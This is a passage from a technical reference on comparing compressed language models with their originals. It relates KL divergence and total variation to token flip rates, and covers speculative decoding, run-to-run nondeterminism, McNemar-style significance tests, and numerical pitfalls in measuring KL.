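### Why the same KL means more flips on some texts

The conversion factor κ ranged from 0.130 to 0.565 across the 54 combinations of model and corpus. These are the flip rates that the two extremes imply:

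| KL (nats) | Flips at the lowest κ (0.130) | Flips at the highest κ (0.565) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| 0.01 | 1.3% | 5.7% |
| 0.03 | 2.3% | 9.8% |
| 0.1 | 4.1% | 17.9% |
| 0.25 | 6.5% | 28.3% |

Much of the range in κ comes from the text. For the nine models measured on all four corpora of generated text, changing the corpus alone changed κ by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6. All nine had their lowest κ on GSM8K and their highest on the Wikipedia continuations.

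The main cause is that the square-root rule applies at each position, but a reported KL divergence is already an average over positions, so a reader can only take the root of the average. This equals the average of the roots only if every position has the same divergence. If a few positions account for most of the divergence, the root of the average is too large.

Suppose two 100-token texts have the same average KL divergence, and that the expected number of flips in each is half the sum of the square roots of its per-token KL divergences. This is close to what Felicio measured.

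| | Divergence spread evenly | Divergence concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| KL at each position | 0.01 at all 100 | 0.0625 at 16, zero at 84 |
| Average KL | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Root of the average | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average of the roots | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Expected token flips | 5 | 2 |

Both texts would go into a report as "0.01 nats", yet one has two and a half times as many changed tokens.

The concentrated text in this example is realistic. The ratio of the average of the roots to the root of the average is 1.0 for the even text and 0.4 for the concentrated one. Felicio found a median ratio of 0.38 on GSM8K and 0.75 on real Wikipedia text. The ratio would be 0.38 if 14% of the positions shared all the divergence equally, and 0.75 if 56% did. In a worked solution to a math problem, most tokens are almost certain, for instance when the model copies a number from the line above, so the two models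 can differ noticeably only at the few remaining positions. An encyclopedia article leaves more choice at almost every position.

The conversion factor can be split exactly into three parts:

flips / √KL = (flips / TV) × (TV / average of the roots) × (average of the roots / root of the average).

The ratio of total variation to the averaged root stayed between 0.44 and 0.51 throughout. The concentration ratio at the end of the formula ranged from 0.31 to 0.82 and accounted for 70% of the variation in the conversion factor. With typical values for the other parts, the formula gives a conversion factor of about 1.00 × 0.47 × 0.38 = 0.18 for GSM8K and 1.24 × 0.47 × 0.75 = 0.44 for Wikipedia text.

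Evaluators could avoid most of the problem by taking the square root of KL at each position before averaging. Reports rarely include this average, and readers can't calculate it from the mean KL.

### Pinsker's inequality

Total variation has no such problem with averaging, because it grows in proportion to ε at every position. Pinsker's inequality connects it to KL divergence:

TV ≤ √(KL / 2).

In the three-token example from the first part of this reference, position A had a KL divergence of 0.032 nats, which allows a total variation of at most 0.126, and the actual total variation was 0.12. Position B had a KL divergence of 0.072 nats, which allows at most 0.19, and the actual value was 0.15. *On f-Divergences* (2018) notes that the smallest KL divergence that can produce a given small total variation is proportional to the square of that variation, as in the derivation above.

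The inequality also holds for averages over a text, because the average of the square roots can't exceed the square root of the average. *Retroactive Advantage Correction* (2026) uses this step in reinforcement learning, where the resulting limit was about ten times too high at small divergences. The limit is tighter for compressed language models. With the typical values above, total variation is about a quarter of the limit on GSM8K and half of it on Wikipedia text.

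An average KL of 0.03 nats therefore guarantees that at most 12.2% of the probability has moved on average. Above 2 nats the bound exceeds 1, the maximum possible total variation, so the inequality gives no information.

KL divergence can be large even when hardly any probability has moved, so a large value doesn't guarantee that many token choices change. In *TVP*, Sharma (2026) gives the example of a rare token whose probability falls by a factor of e^M. If the original model gave the token a probability of 0.01 and M is 5, the token adds 0.05 nats to the KL sum but less than 0.01 to total variation. If a single other token has the remaining 99%, it gains what the rare token loses, which lowers the KL divergence to 0.040 nats. Total variation is then 0.0099, while Pinsker's inequality would allow up to 0.14. The top token has become slightly more likely, so greedy decoding still chooses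 it.

### Why total variation nearly equals the flip rate

Across all 802 copies, the ratio of token flip rate to total variation had a median of 1.05, and it was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of them. So when 6% of the probability moved, about 6% of the top tokens changed. Felicio didn't have to fit a constant to get this result. The ratio varied somewhat with the text, from 1.00 on GSM8K to 1.21 on real Wikipedia text.

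A simple case shows where the number one comes from. Suppose that only two tokens compete at each position. If the margin in log probability is g, the leading token has probability σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)), which is one half at a tie and approaches 1 as the margin grows. A small change Δg in the margin moves an amount of probability equal to the slope of this curve times |Δg|. Now suppose also that all margins are equally common, with density ρ. Averaging over positions gives

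TV ≈ ρ E|Δg| × (total rise of σ from g = 0 upwards) = ½ ρ E|Δg|,

because σ rises from ½ to 1. This is the same expression as for the token flip rate, so the ratio is exactly one. Positions near a tie produce flips, and positions further from a tie lose or gain some probability without flipping. In this idealised case the two totals are equal.

Real text departs from both assumptions. Small margins are more common than larger ones, which pushes the ratio above one. Tokens outside the leading pair also gain and lose probability, which pushes the ratio below one. The leading pair accounted for only 32% to 84% of total variation. These effects largely cancel because both arise when many tokens are plausible, which makes margins small and spreads the change in probability over more tokens.

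To test this account, Felicio added random noise to the original models' logits, scaled it to match each compressed copy's KL divergence, and calculated the resulting ratio. The calculated ratios differed from the measured ones by a median of 3.2%. The ratio therefore seems to be a property of the original model's probabilities, which compressed copies share as long as compression acts like noise with no preferred direction.

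Once a constant has been fitted for a given model and text, total variation predicts the flip rate of another copy of the model only slightly better than the square root of KL does, with a median error of 1.6% against 2.4%. Total variation has a larger advantage when the constant is unknown, because the number of flips per unit of total variation varied by a factor of only 1.33 across models and corpora, compared with 4.0 for the square root of KL.

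### A bound that always holds, and why it is not enough

The near-equality has been observed in real compressed models, but only a weaker statement can be proved for every pair of models. If the top token at a position changes, the total variation at that position is at least half the gap between the original model's probabilities for its two most likely tokens.

The proof takes a few lines. Let i be the original's top token and j the derived model's, let p and q be the two distributions, and let δ be the original's margin, p(i) minus the probability of its second choice. Since j can't be more probable than the second choice under the original,

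δ ≤ p(i) − p(j).

The derived model prefers j, so q(j) − q(i) is zero or positive, and adding it to the right-hand side keeps the inequality true:

δ ≤ [p(i) − q(i)] + [q(j) − p(j)].

The left bracket is how much probability token i lost, and the right bracket is how much token j gained. The losses across all tokens add up to the total variation (TV), and so do the gains. Neither bracket can therefore exceed TV, so δ ≤ 2 TV.

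In the three-token example, position A had a margin of 0.20, so it needed a total variation of at least 0.10 to flip. Its total variation was 0.12, and it did flip. Position B had a margin of 0.84, so it needed at least 0.42. Its total variation was only 0.15, so no rearrangement of probability of that size could have flipped it.

This leads to a limit for a whole text. Choose any threshold h, and let F(h) be the share of positions with margins below h. The other positions can flip only if their total variation is at least h/2, and at most a share 2 TV/h of all positions can have that much, because otherwise the average would be higher than it is. Therefore

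token flip rate ≤ F(h) + 2 TV/h.

If the average total variation is 0.05 and a quarter of the positions have margins below 0.5, the limit on the share of tokens that flip is 0.25 + 0.20, or 45%. At the usual ratio, about 5% would flip. Felicio checked the single-position statement at 2.76 million flipped positions and found no exceptions. However, typical copies reached only 16% of the limit for a whole text.

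This bound permits almost any ratio of flips to total variation, so the ratio near one doesn't follow from it. A copy that changed the probabilities only at positions with a margin of 0.02, moving just over 0.01 to reverse the order, would produce nearly 100 flips per unit of total variation. Another copy could move 0.3 at every position with a margin of 0.9 and flip nothing. Compressed models resemble neither copy, since their changes are neither concentrated at positions with small margins nor absent from them.

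### Comparing figures from different reports

People choosing between two quantized models often have only published figures to compare, taken from different models or test texts. Felicio looked at all pairs of copies whose token flip rates differed by at least 10% and counted how often the copy with more flips had the lower divergence.

| Pairs compared | Misordered by KL | Misordered by total variation |
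|---|---|---|
| Same model, same corpus | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different corpora | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and corpora | 10.8% | 1.3% |

With the typical factors calculated above, a copy with a KL of 0.04 nats on GSM8K would change about 3.6% of its top tokens. A copy with a KL of 0.02 nats on Wikipedia text would change more of them, about 6.2%, despite its lower KL.

Ordering the two copies correctly only shows which one changed more tokens on its own test text. A better test might show that the other copy is further from its original. The Wikipedia copy, for example, may have flipped more tokens only because Wikipedia has more positions where the top tokens are nearly tied. Total variation puts the two figures on the same scale, but a fair comparison of two compression methods still requires testing both on the same text. Equal divergences also don't imply equal losses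 in accuracy.

Anyone who can run both models should simply count the flips. Counting takes the same single pass over the text as calculating a divergence.

### Two tests with predictions registered in advance

Felicio developed the analysis as the results came in, which makes it easy to find patterns that hold only in the data at hand. To guard against this, Felicio ran two more tests and recorded the predictions and pass marks before generating any data for them.

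One test used a new kind of text, Python solutions to short programming tasks, with eight of the models from the main study.

| Prediction | Pass mark | Result | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent of KL | 0.459 to 0.578 | 0.48 to 0.57 | 8 of 8 |
| Flips per unit of total variation | 0.76 to 1.29 | 0.98 to 1.05 | 8 of 8 |
| Total variation per unit of averaged root of KL | 0.44 to 0.51 | 0.41 to 0.46 | 4 of 8 |
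| Conversion factor, predicted from concentration | error up to 15% | error of 5 to 25% | 3 of 8 |
| All kinds of compression on one KL curve | within 5.5% | worst cases off by 6.7 to 42.6% | 0 of 8 |

Total variation passed its test, but the permitted range was wide, so the narrow spread of the actual results is better evidence than the pass. The requirement of a single KL curve was too strict, and only 38% of the model and corpus combinations in the main study would have met it. Even so, the typical deviation from the curve was three times as large on code as before, so the finding that all methods are interchangeable at equal KL doesn't hold for code.

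Pruning was a large part of the reason. Deleting half the weights spread the divergence more evenly over the code than other methods did, so pruned models had more flips at the same KL. SparseGPT typically produced 21% more flips than the curve predicted, and Wanda 12% more. When Felicio repeated the comparison with total variation instead of KL, the median deviation fell from 7.5% to 2.7%. The comparison using total variation was not among the registered predictions.

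The other test used three new models: Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and Granite-3.3-8B. In the main study, Felicio had mostly simulated compression by rounding the weights and then computing at ordinary precision. In this test, some copies ran on the low-precision software that people use in practice, and three were quantized versions that Qwen's developers had published. The exponent of KL stayed within its range in all 12 combinations of model and corpus. Flips per unit of total variation stayed between 0.89 and 1.29 for 37 of the 38 copies whose compression was not simulated.

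Several other criteria failed, mostly because of Mistral-Nemo. On code, the median ratio was 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.987 for Granite, both below the pass mark of 0.99. At least 90% of each model's copies had to fall within the usual range on every corpus, but only 75% of Mistral-Nemo's did on Wikipedia text and 58% on code. Felicio also used each model's ratio on one corpus to predict its flips on another. The median error was 9.5% for Qwen, 9.8% for Granite and 15.6% for Mistral-Nemo, which exceeded the 10% limit. Doing the same with KL gave errors between 34% and 53%.

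An 8-bit floating-point format remains untested because 10 of its 12 runs produced invalid numbers. On this evidence, a flip rate estimated from total variation can be off by 10 to 15% on an unfamiliar model, and one estimated from KL with a borrowed conversion factor can be off by half.

### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, the number of tokens on which two models agree directly determines the speedup. A large model normally needs one full pass to write each token, but it can check several tokens in a single pass. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) used this in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* to make an 11-billion-parameter model run two to three times faster without changing its output.

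A small, fast draft model first proposes a few tokens. The main model then calculates its own probabilities for all of them at once and goes through them in order. If the main model gives a proposed token x the probability p(x) and the draft model gives it q(x), the procedure accepts x with probability

min(1, p(x)/q(x)).

When it first rejects a proposed token, it discards the remaining proposals and draws a replacement from the tokens that are more probable under the main model than under the draft, each weighted by the difference. If it accepts every proposal, the same pass yields one extra token.

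The draft proposes x with probability q(x), so it proposes x and gets it accepted with probability min(p(x), q(x)). Summed over all tokens, the chance of acceptance is

Σ min(p(x), q(x)) = 1 − TV.

The replacements supply exactly the missing p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)) for each token, so the output follows the main model's distribution. For position A in the three-token example, with the derived model as the draft, the minimums are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.18. They add up to 0.88, which is one minus the total variation of 0.12.

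Under greedy decoding, the main model accepts a proposed token only if that token is its own top choice, so it would always reject the proposal at position A. The acceptance rate is then the top-token agreement, and total variation can predict it only if the flip rate tracks total variation.

The speed depends strongly on this rate. If each token is accepted independently with probability α and the draft proposes γ tokens, Leviathan and colleagues show that one pass of the main model yields on average

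(1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

tokens. With five proposals, that is 4.7 tokens at an acceptance rate of 90% and 3.7 at 80%.

Felicio tested the prediction on 43 pairs of main and draft models solving GSM8K problems. In 23 pairs the draft was a compressed copy of the main model, and in 20 it was a smaller model from the same family. Total variation predicted the token flip rate with an average error of 4.3% for the compressed copies and 3.6% for the smaller models. KL with a conversion factor fitted on the same problems had errors of 9.3% and 12.5%. With a factor from the main model's wider corpus, the errors rose to 16.6% and 43.5%.

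The formula that assumes independent tokens overestimated acceptance for all 43 pairs, by a little over two percentage points on average, because disagreements cluster. We can correct for this using the full sequence of agreements and disagreements along the text, but not using any single average.

Felicio then ran 12 pairs on mathematics and code in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. For greedy decoding, total variation predicted acceptance with average errors of 1.1% to 2.4%, compared with 2.5% to 5.1% for KL on mathematics and 18% to 22% on code. With sampling, total variation's advantage was less consistent, and KL did better for both main models on mathematics. Choosing a draft by total variation also did not reliably give the fastest one, because a compressed draft's speed also depends on how efficiently the software runs it. Drafts chosen by total variation reached 85%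 to 100% of the best measured speed-up, and those chosen by KL reached 93% to 100%.

Sharma shows that training a draft model on total variation gives almost no signal for tokens to which the main model assigns high probability and the draft assigns almost none. A new draft most needs correcting on these tokens, and KL gives a strong signal for them. Mixing in a small amount of KL clearly helped drafts trained from scratch. Sharma's own method starts with an objective close to KL and gradually shifts to total variation.

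### Where the relation breaks down

*Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026), an independent replication, shows how much the number of flips implied by a given KL divergence depends on compression acting like undirected noise. Khan and Tiwari compressed Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that reads a question with a list of options and returns a probability for each. Laya makes one choice per question instead of one per token, so a flip here means that the compressed model chooses a different option from the original.

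On 1,221 questions similar to the model's training data, rounding the weights gave a median of 0.92 flips per unit of total variation, close to Felicio's result for language models. Deleting layers gave a median of 0.07. Deleting the top six layers moved 44% of the probability on average but changed only 0.7% of the decisions on a slightly larger set of questions. The shortened model became much less confident but ranked the options in nearly the same order, as it would if the temperature were raised.

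The ratio also changed on unfamiliar questions. For rounding, it rose to 1.83 on 800 questions from public benchmarks, where Laya was right only 37% of the time. Khan and Tiwari had predicted that it would fall below 0.6. They suggest that it rose because more of Laya's choices were close, though they did not test this separately. Laya's margin was below 1 nat on 59% of the benchmark questions, compared with 4% of the familiar ones.

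Rounding also lowered Laya's margins, by an amount that grew from 0.02 nats at 8 bits to 1.23 nats at 3 bits, whereas the square-root formula assumes that margins move equally in both directions. Laya is a small model of a different type, so these results don't overturn those for language models, but they make it risky to read total variation as a flip rate for a copy with deleted layers. Only 24 of Felicio's 802 copies had lost whole layers.

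Felicio later found ratios between 1.03 and 1.21 for two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The study did not cover distillation or ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is the more doubtful case because it is meant to make particular tokens more likely and others less likely, and such targeted changes can cause many more or many fewer flips than noise of the same size. Free generation is also untested, because all the measurements used teacher forcing.

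## How much of a measured difference is noise or an artefact?

Running the same model twice can change some of its answers. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct twice on 25,282 benchmark questions, using the same command. Accuracy moved by 0.02 points, but 331 answers (1.3%) flipped between right and wrong. Some of the flips, token changes and KL divergence measured between a model and its compressed copy would therefore also appear between two runs of the original, and some may come from errors in the calculation.

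### Why one model gives two answers

Sampled outputs vary between runs. Greedy decoding should give the same text every time, but computers round after every addition, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. For example, if a computer keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. A language model adds up thousands of products for each logit, so a different order gives slightly different logits.

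Researchers disagree about what changes the order of addition. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute it to the scheduling of parallel threads on the graphics processor (GPU). *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, disputes this because a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same inputs returns identical results. It attributes the change to the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. The software picks an order of addition that suits the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server.

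Thinking Machines requested 1,000 greedy completions of one prompt about Richard Feynman from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 completions matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that always adds numbers in the same order, all 1,000 completions were identical, but that software took 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate speed test.

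Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) provide further evidence for the batch explanation in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* They ran each text alone twice and never found a difference. When they ran the same texts in batches of 32, a small Qwen model changed its top token at 320 of 32,640 positions in BF16, at 45 in FP16 and at none in FP32. These number formats store 7, 10 and 23 binary digits of precision, and BF16 is the usual choice for running language models. In a related FP16 test, all 62 changes occurred where the two highest logits were less than 0.05 apart, which was true of only 4.3% of positions. Batch noise therefore affects the same near-ties as compression does.

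A quick check can easily miss the noise that batch size causes. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's BF16 tests, batch size made no difference with texts of 512 tokens. With texts of 384 tokens, a batch of 8 changed the margin at 53.5% of positions, while a batch of 32 changed it at none. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt alone and in four kinds of batch, and only the batch of 8 produced a different text, starting at token 58.

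Small differences have more opportunities to grow in long answers. Yuan and colleagues ran four models on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, over 90% of the answers to MATH-500 problems diverged at some point when the model ran in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Its BF16 accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.0 points on MATH-500 and 9.2 points on the AIME 2024 contest. The AIME figure is higher partly because the contest has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. The AIME scores did not vary in FP32, but FP32 doubles memory use and running time.

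### Testing whether losses outnumber gains

Random noise should produce about as many gains as losses, so an excess of losses is evidence that a copy is worse. The statistician Quinn McNemar showed in 1947 how to test for this using only the questions on which the two models differ. Kübler and colleagues apply an exact, one-sided version. If the copy is no worse than the original, each flip is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like the toss of a coin. With L losses among n flips, the p-value is the chance of at least L heads in n tosses:

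p = (1/2ⁿ) Σ C(n, k), with the sum running from k = L to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n flips.

In the earlier 1,000-question example, the copy had 30 losses and 27 gains. A fair coin tossed 57 times gives at least 30 heads about 40% of the time, so p is about 0.40 and there is no good evidence of harm. If the copy had 60 losses and the same 27 gains, accuracy would fall from 60.0% to 56.7%. For an equally good copy with 87 losses and gains in total, at least 60 would be losses only about three times in 10,000, so p would be about 0.0003.

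Pairing the answers makes the test much more sensitive. If we treated 60.0% and 56.7% as scores from two unrelated sets of 1,000 questions, the standard error of their difference would be 2.2 points, and the drop would be only 1.5 standard errors (p about 0.07). But both models answered the same questions, most of them with the same result. The standard error is then approximately

√(answer flip rate / N) = √(0.087 / 1,000) = 0.93 points,

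so the drop is 3.5 standard errors.

Kübler and colleagues tested compressed copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as well as the unchanged weights run in different ways. They calculated the p-values from all six benchmarks combined.

| Change from the first run | Losses | Gains | Answer flips | Accuracy change (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same command again | 163 | 168 | 1.3% | +0.02 | 0.63 |
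| One GPU instead of eight | 302 | 305 | 2.4% | +0.01 | 0.56 |
| Different GPU type | 327 | 363 | 2.7% | +0.14 | 0.92 |
| 8-bit floating point (FP8) | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8-bit KV cache and attention | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | −0.79 | 0.000017 |
| 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | 12.6% | −1.73 | below 10⁻¹⁴ |

The drop of 0.79 points, which many evaluators would dismiss as noise, is 4.2 standard errors when the answers are paired (p = 1.69e-05) and about 1.8 when the two scores are treated as independent. Nearly all of the net loss came from two benchmarks, with 101 more losses than gains on difficult mathematics problems and 86 more on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU.

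A high p-value doesn't show that a copy is harmless. With 1,000 questions and a flip rate of 5.7%, a copy that really was one point worse would pass the test at the usual 5% level about 63% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop, the number of questions needed is roughly

N ≈ 6.2 × flip rate / drop².

Detecting a one-point drop takes about 5,600 questions if 9% of answers flip, and 2,500 if 4% do. A higher flip rate makes a drop of the same size harder to detect because more answers change at random in both directions.

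Evaluators can save time by leaving out questions that are unlikely to flip, because questions with the same result in both models add nothing to the test. Kübler and colleagues ran the original model ten times on MMLU-Pro with random sampling and removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This removed almost half the questions but kept 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit weights and 89% of those caused by the 8-bit cache. The shortened set can't be used to report ordinary accuracy.

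### Combining several benchmarks

Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to reach one verdict from several benchmarks.

The pooled test adds up all losses and all gains, as in the table above. It works best when a copy gets slightly worse at everything, but a large benchmark with no change can hide serious harm on a small one.

The max-drop test checks for harm on a single benchmark. It calculates (losses − gains) / √(losses + gains) for each of the six benchmarks and takes the highest value. Picking the worst of six results would make almost any copy look bad, so the test simulates coin tosses for all six benchmarks many times and counts how often the highest simulated value is at least as large as the observed one.

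Fisher's method combines the separate p-values into one number,

χ² = −2 Σ ln pᵢ,

and compares it with a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per benchmark. It is a compromise between the other two.

The three tests can disagree, as they did for an 8-bit copy with 16-bit activations. It had 577 losses and 549 gains overall, and the pooled test gave p = 0.21. The max-drop and Fisher tests both gave p-values of about 0.013, because the copy had 17 losses and 4 gains on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Kübler and colleagues count a copy as degraded if any of the three p-values is below 5%, so this one counts as degraded. That rule can wrongly flag up to 15% of harmless copies, and the study tested 13 lossy variants, so 13 more losses than gains on one small benchmark isn't strong evidence of degradation.

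Evaluators often run reasoning models several times on each question. They can't count the repeats as extra questions, because repeating the same 30 questions enough times would make any difference look significant. Kübler and colleagues average the runs for each question. They then randomly swap the two models' averages within each question, repeat this many times, and count how often the resulting drop is at least as large as the observed one.

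### A copy can pass with thousands of changed answers

The FP8 copy flipped 2,201 answers but still passed all three tests, because slightly more answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong. McNemar's test detects a net loss of accuracy, so a model can pass it with any number of flips if they balance out.

Kübler and colleagues regard this as a strength. They criticise Dutta and colleagues for treating flips as a sign of degradation without noticing that unchanged models flip too, and they argue that there is no principled null hypothesis for a flip rate. With a 5% limit on flips, the FP8 copy would fail even though it lost no accuracy. A 70-billion-parameter Llama with an 8-bit cache would pass because it flipped 4.2% of its answers, although 453 of those flips turned a right answer wrong and 395 did the reverse (p = 0.025).

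The criticism is right about fixed limits, but noise doesn't explain most of the FP8 copy's flips. On MMLU-Pro, the copy flipped 850 answers. Rerunning the original model flipped none, and running it on another type of GPU flipped 183. Results are much noisier on the mathematics problems, for which the model writes out a solution. Rerunning the original flipped 328 answers there, and the FP8 copy flipped 801. A rerun of the original on the same benchmark therefore gives a usable baseline for flips, even without a formal null hypothesis. Where individual answers matter, evaluators should consider the flips above that baseline as well as McNemar's test.

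The test also cannot identify the cause of a drop. A 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 17.7%, compared with 57.2% for the original, with a p-value of almost zero. When Kübler and colleagues spot-checked the same file in other software, the drop was much smaller, which suggested a bug in vLLM.

### KL divergence between two runs of the same weights

Measurements of top-token agreement and KL divergence also contain noise. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in several ways on 2,048 positions of Wikipedia text. They compared each run with a normal run in batches of eight.

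| Format and change | KL (nats) | Top token differs |
|---|---|---|
| FP32, one text at a time | 0.00000000006 | 0.0% |
| FP16, one text at a time | 0.000018 | 0.3% |
| BF16, one text at a time | 0.0011 | 2.0% |
| BF16, token by token with a KV cache | 0.0011 | 1.9% |
| BF16, different attention code | 0.039 | 8.0% |

Yang and colleagues also measured an 8-bit GPTQ copy of this model, in FP16, at 0.00045 nats. That is less than half the difference that a change in batch size causes in BF16, so an evaluation in BF16 could hardly distinguish this copy from the original. Changing the attention code moved the probabilities about as much as 4-bit quantization does in the llama.cpp figures for Llama 3 8B. This may be peculiar to the model, because the same code produced only invalid numbers in FP16. Still, an evaluator who ran the original and the copy with different attention code could mistake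 this software difference for the effect of compression.

### How llama.cpp measures a copy

llama.cpp compares two models in two runs. In the first, the original reads the test text, and the program saves its logits at every position. For Llama 3 and Wikitext-2 the file takes up 37 GiB. In the second, the quantized copy reads the same text, and the program compares its logits with the saved ones. It prints the mean KL divergence, percentiles of the values at single positions, and top-token agreement.

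To save space, llama.cpp rounds the saved logits to 16-bit integers, which adds error to the measured KL divergence. For Llama 3 8B, even the original model differs from its own saved logits by 0.00055 nats. The 8-bit copy's divergence of 0.00136 nats includes this error. If the rounding is unrelated to the quantization, the two contributions roughly add up, and quantization accounts for only about 0.0008 nats. The rounding error hardly matters for the 4-bit copy, whose divergence is 0.031 nats.

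llama.cpp also prints the change in the probability of the token that actually comes next in the text. Its documentation suggests comparing the two ends of this distribution. If large rises and large falls are about equal, quantization has mostly added noise, and if the falls are larger, the model has become worse. The reasoning resembles that behind comparing gains and losses. In the 8-bit copy of Llama 3 8B, the most affected 0.1% of tokens at each end lost at least 6.6 percentage points or gained at least 6.4. In the 4-bit copy (q4_K_M) they lost at least 56 or gained at least 27. The mean change in the 4-bit copy was only −0.6 points, so the average gives little idea of the damage to a few tokens.

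A mean KL divergence can hide rare large changes in the same way. When llama.cpp's contributors compared the BF16 and FP16 versions of Llama 3 8B, the mean was 0.000025 nats, the 99.9th percentile was 0.0008 and the maximum was 0.012, almost 500 times the mean. A high percentile from one report can't be compared with a mean from another.

### One copy, many KL divergences

The reported uncertainty of a mean KL is usually small. For the 4-bit Llama, it is 0.0002 nats on a value of 0.031. But this covers only chance variation within the chosen text. Using a different text can change the mean KL far more, and it also changes the number of flips per unit of KL.

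*GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark*, from the benchmark site localbench, describes a more demanding test that uses about 250,000 tokens of programming, chat, tool use, science, non-Latin scripts and long documents. Inputs run up to about 30,000 tokens, and each conversation includes the formatting the model normally receives. According to localbench, 4-bit copies that score 0.01 to 0.03 nats on short Wikipedia passages score higher on this test because the text is harder for quantized models.

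Results for compressed KV caches show how much the mixture of texts matters. *Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 with q8_0 and q4_0 KV cache*, by localbench, tested models whose weights were unchanged and whose cache was stored in fewer bits. With a 4-bit cache, the two Qwen models had overall KL divergences of 0.087 and 0.117 nats. Almost all of this divergence came from long documents, where KL reached 0.581 nats, and from tool use, at 0.086, while the other categories stayed near zero. The average would have been much higher if the test had included more long documents, and the cache would have looked almost harmless if it had included none. The effect also depends on the model. With an 8-bit cache, KL ranged from 0.024 nats for one Qwen model to 0.377 for one Gemma model.

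The text used to prepare a copy also affects its measured difference from the original. Some llama.cpp files are made with an importance matrix, which uses sample text to identify the weights that most need to stay accurate. For the 2-bit version of Llama 3 8B (q2_K), this reduced KL from 0.445 to 0.332 nats without changing the file's label or size. The sample text and the test text both came from Wikitext, so the improvement may be smaller on other material.

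The direction of KL matters little for small changes and more for large ones. In the earlier three-token example, KL at position A is 0.032 nats with the original first and 0.033 with the derived model first. At position B, the values are 0.072 and 0.092. Neither llama.cpp's documentation nor localbench's description of its method specifies the direction. The direction is also easy to reverse by accident, because the standard KL function in PyTorch, the most common machine learning library, takes the derived model's log probabilities before the original's probabilities.

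Many programs return only the most probable tokens, so evaluators often calculate KL from a shortened list. localbench uses the 40 most probable tokens from each model. If a token appears in only one list, localbench assumes that its log probability in the other model is 2 below the lowest in that model's list. Suppose the original gives a token a probability of 0.01, and the token is missing from the copy's list, where the lowest probability is 0.0001. The assumed probability is then 0.0000135, and the token adds 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.0000135) = 0.066 nats. The correct contribution would be 0.046 nats if the token had only just missed the list, and 0.115 nats if its real probability were 0.0000001.

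localbench considers such errors negligible because 40 tokens cover nearly all the probability. This is plausible for most positions, and Felicio's similar shortcut with 64 tokens made little difference. The approximation is riskier for badly damaged copies, which are more likely to push one of the original's favoured tokens off the list.

### Rounding errors in the KL calculation

KL divergence can't be negative, but PyTorch users have reported negative values since 2019. Yang and colleagues traced the problem to rounding. When two distributions are close, the positive and negative terms of the KL sum almost cancel. At position A of the three-token example, terms of up to 0.112 sum to 0.032. The cancellation gets worse as the models get closer, because KL shrinks with the square of the differences. FP16 has a relative rounding error of up to about 0.0005, which is as large as the KL divergence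 of a good 8-bit copy.

Yang and colleagues tested six quantized copies of the small Qwen model on 16,384 tokens. In FP16, PyTorch's usual KL function underestimated the mean KL by 19.0% for the 8-bit GPTQ copy and 4.4% for an 8-bit copy made by plain rounding. It gave negative values at 30.2% of positions for the GPTQ copy and 12.3% for the rounded one. For the 3-bit and 4-bit copies, which had KL divergences between 0.1 and 1 nat, the error was at most 0.1%.

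Replacing negative values with zero, as is usually advised, pushes the average upwards because it leaves the positive errors in place. Two other PyTorch options failed in FP16. One returned a KL of exactly zero for both 8-bit copies, because it also divides by the vocabulary size, which made the result too small to represent. The other returned infinity, because about 38% of the probabilities had been rounded to zero.

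These errors can affect decisions. Developers sometimes quantize one layer at a time to measure its effect, then keep the layers with the highest KL divergence in 16 bits. With the usual function in FP16, 19 of 378 pairs of layers were in the wrong order, but the right layers were still selected. With a different function in BF16, 158 pairs were in the wrong order and four of the eight layers selected were wrong, which raised the finished model's KL divergence by 9.8%.

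Yang and colleagues recommend calculating KL directly from the logits with a formula that adds only non-negative terms. A simpler method, converting the model's FP16 logits to FP32 before calculating the probabilities, reduced the error in the mean KL to 0.0% for all six copies, though the KL at some individual positions was still wrong.

Neither remedy helps if a program has already rounded the logits to a coarser format. When Yang and colleagues converted the FP16 logits to BF16 first, the KL of the 8-bit copies changed by 31% to 124%, even with the accurate formula. The formula correctly computes the divergence between the rounded logits, but that differs from the divergence between the models.

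### Exact ties in BF16

BF16 can also make the top token ambiguous. Between 8 and 16, it can represent only multiples of 0.0625. Logits of 12.51 and 12.49 both become 12.5, so the two tokens tie for first and the software must break the tie by an arbitrary rule, such as taking the lower token number. Two programs with different rules would pick different tokens from identical logits, which counts as a flip even though KL is zero.

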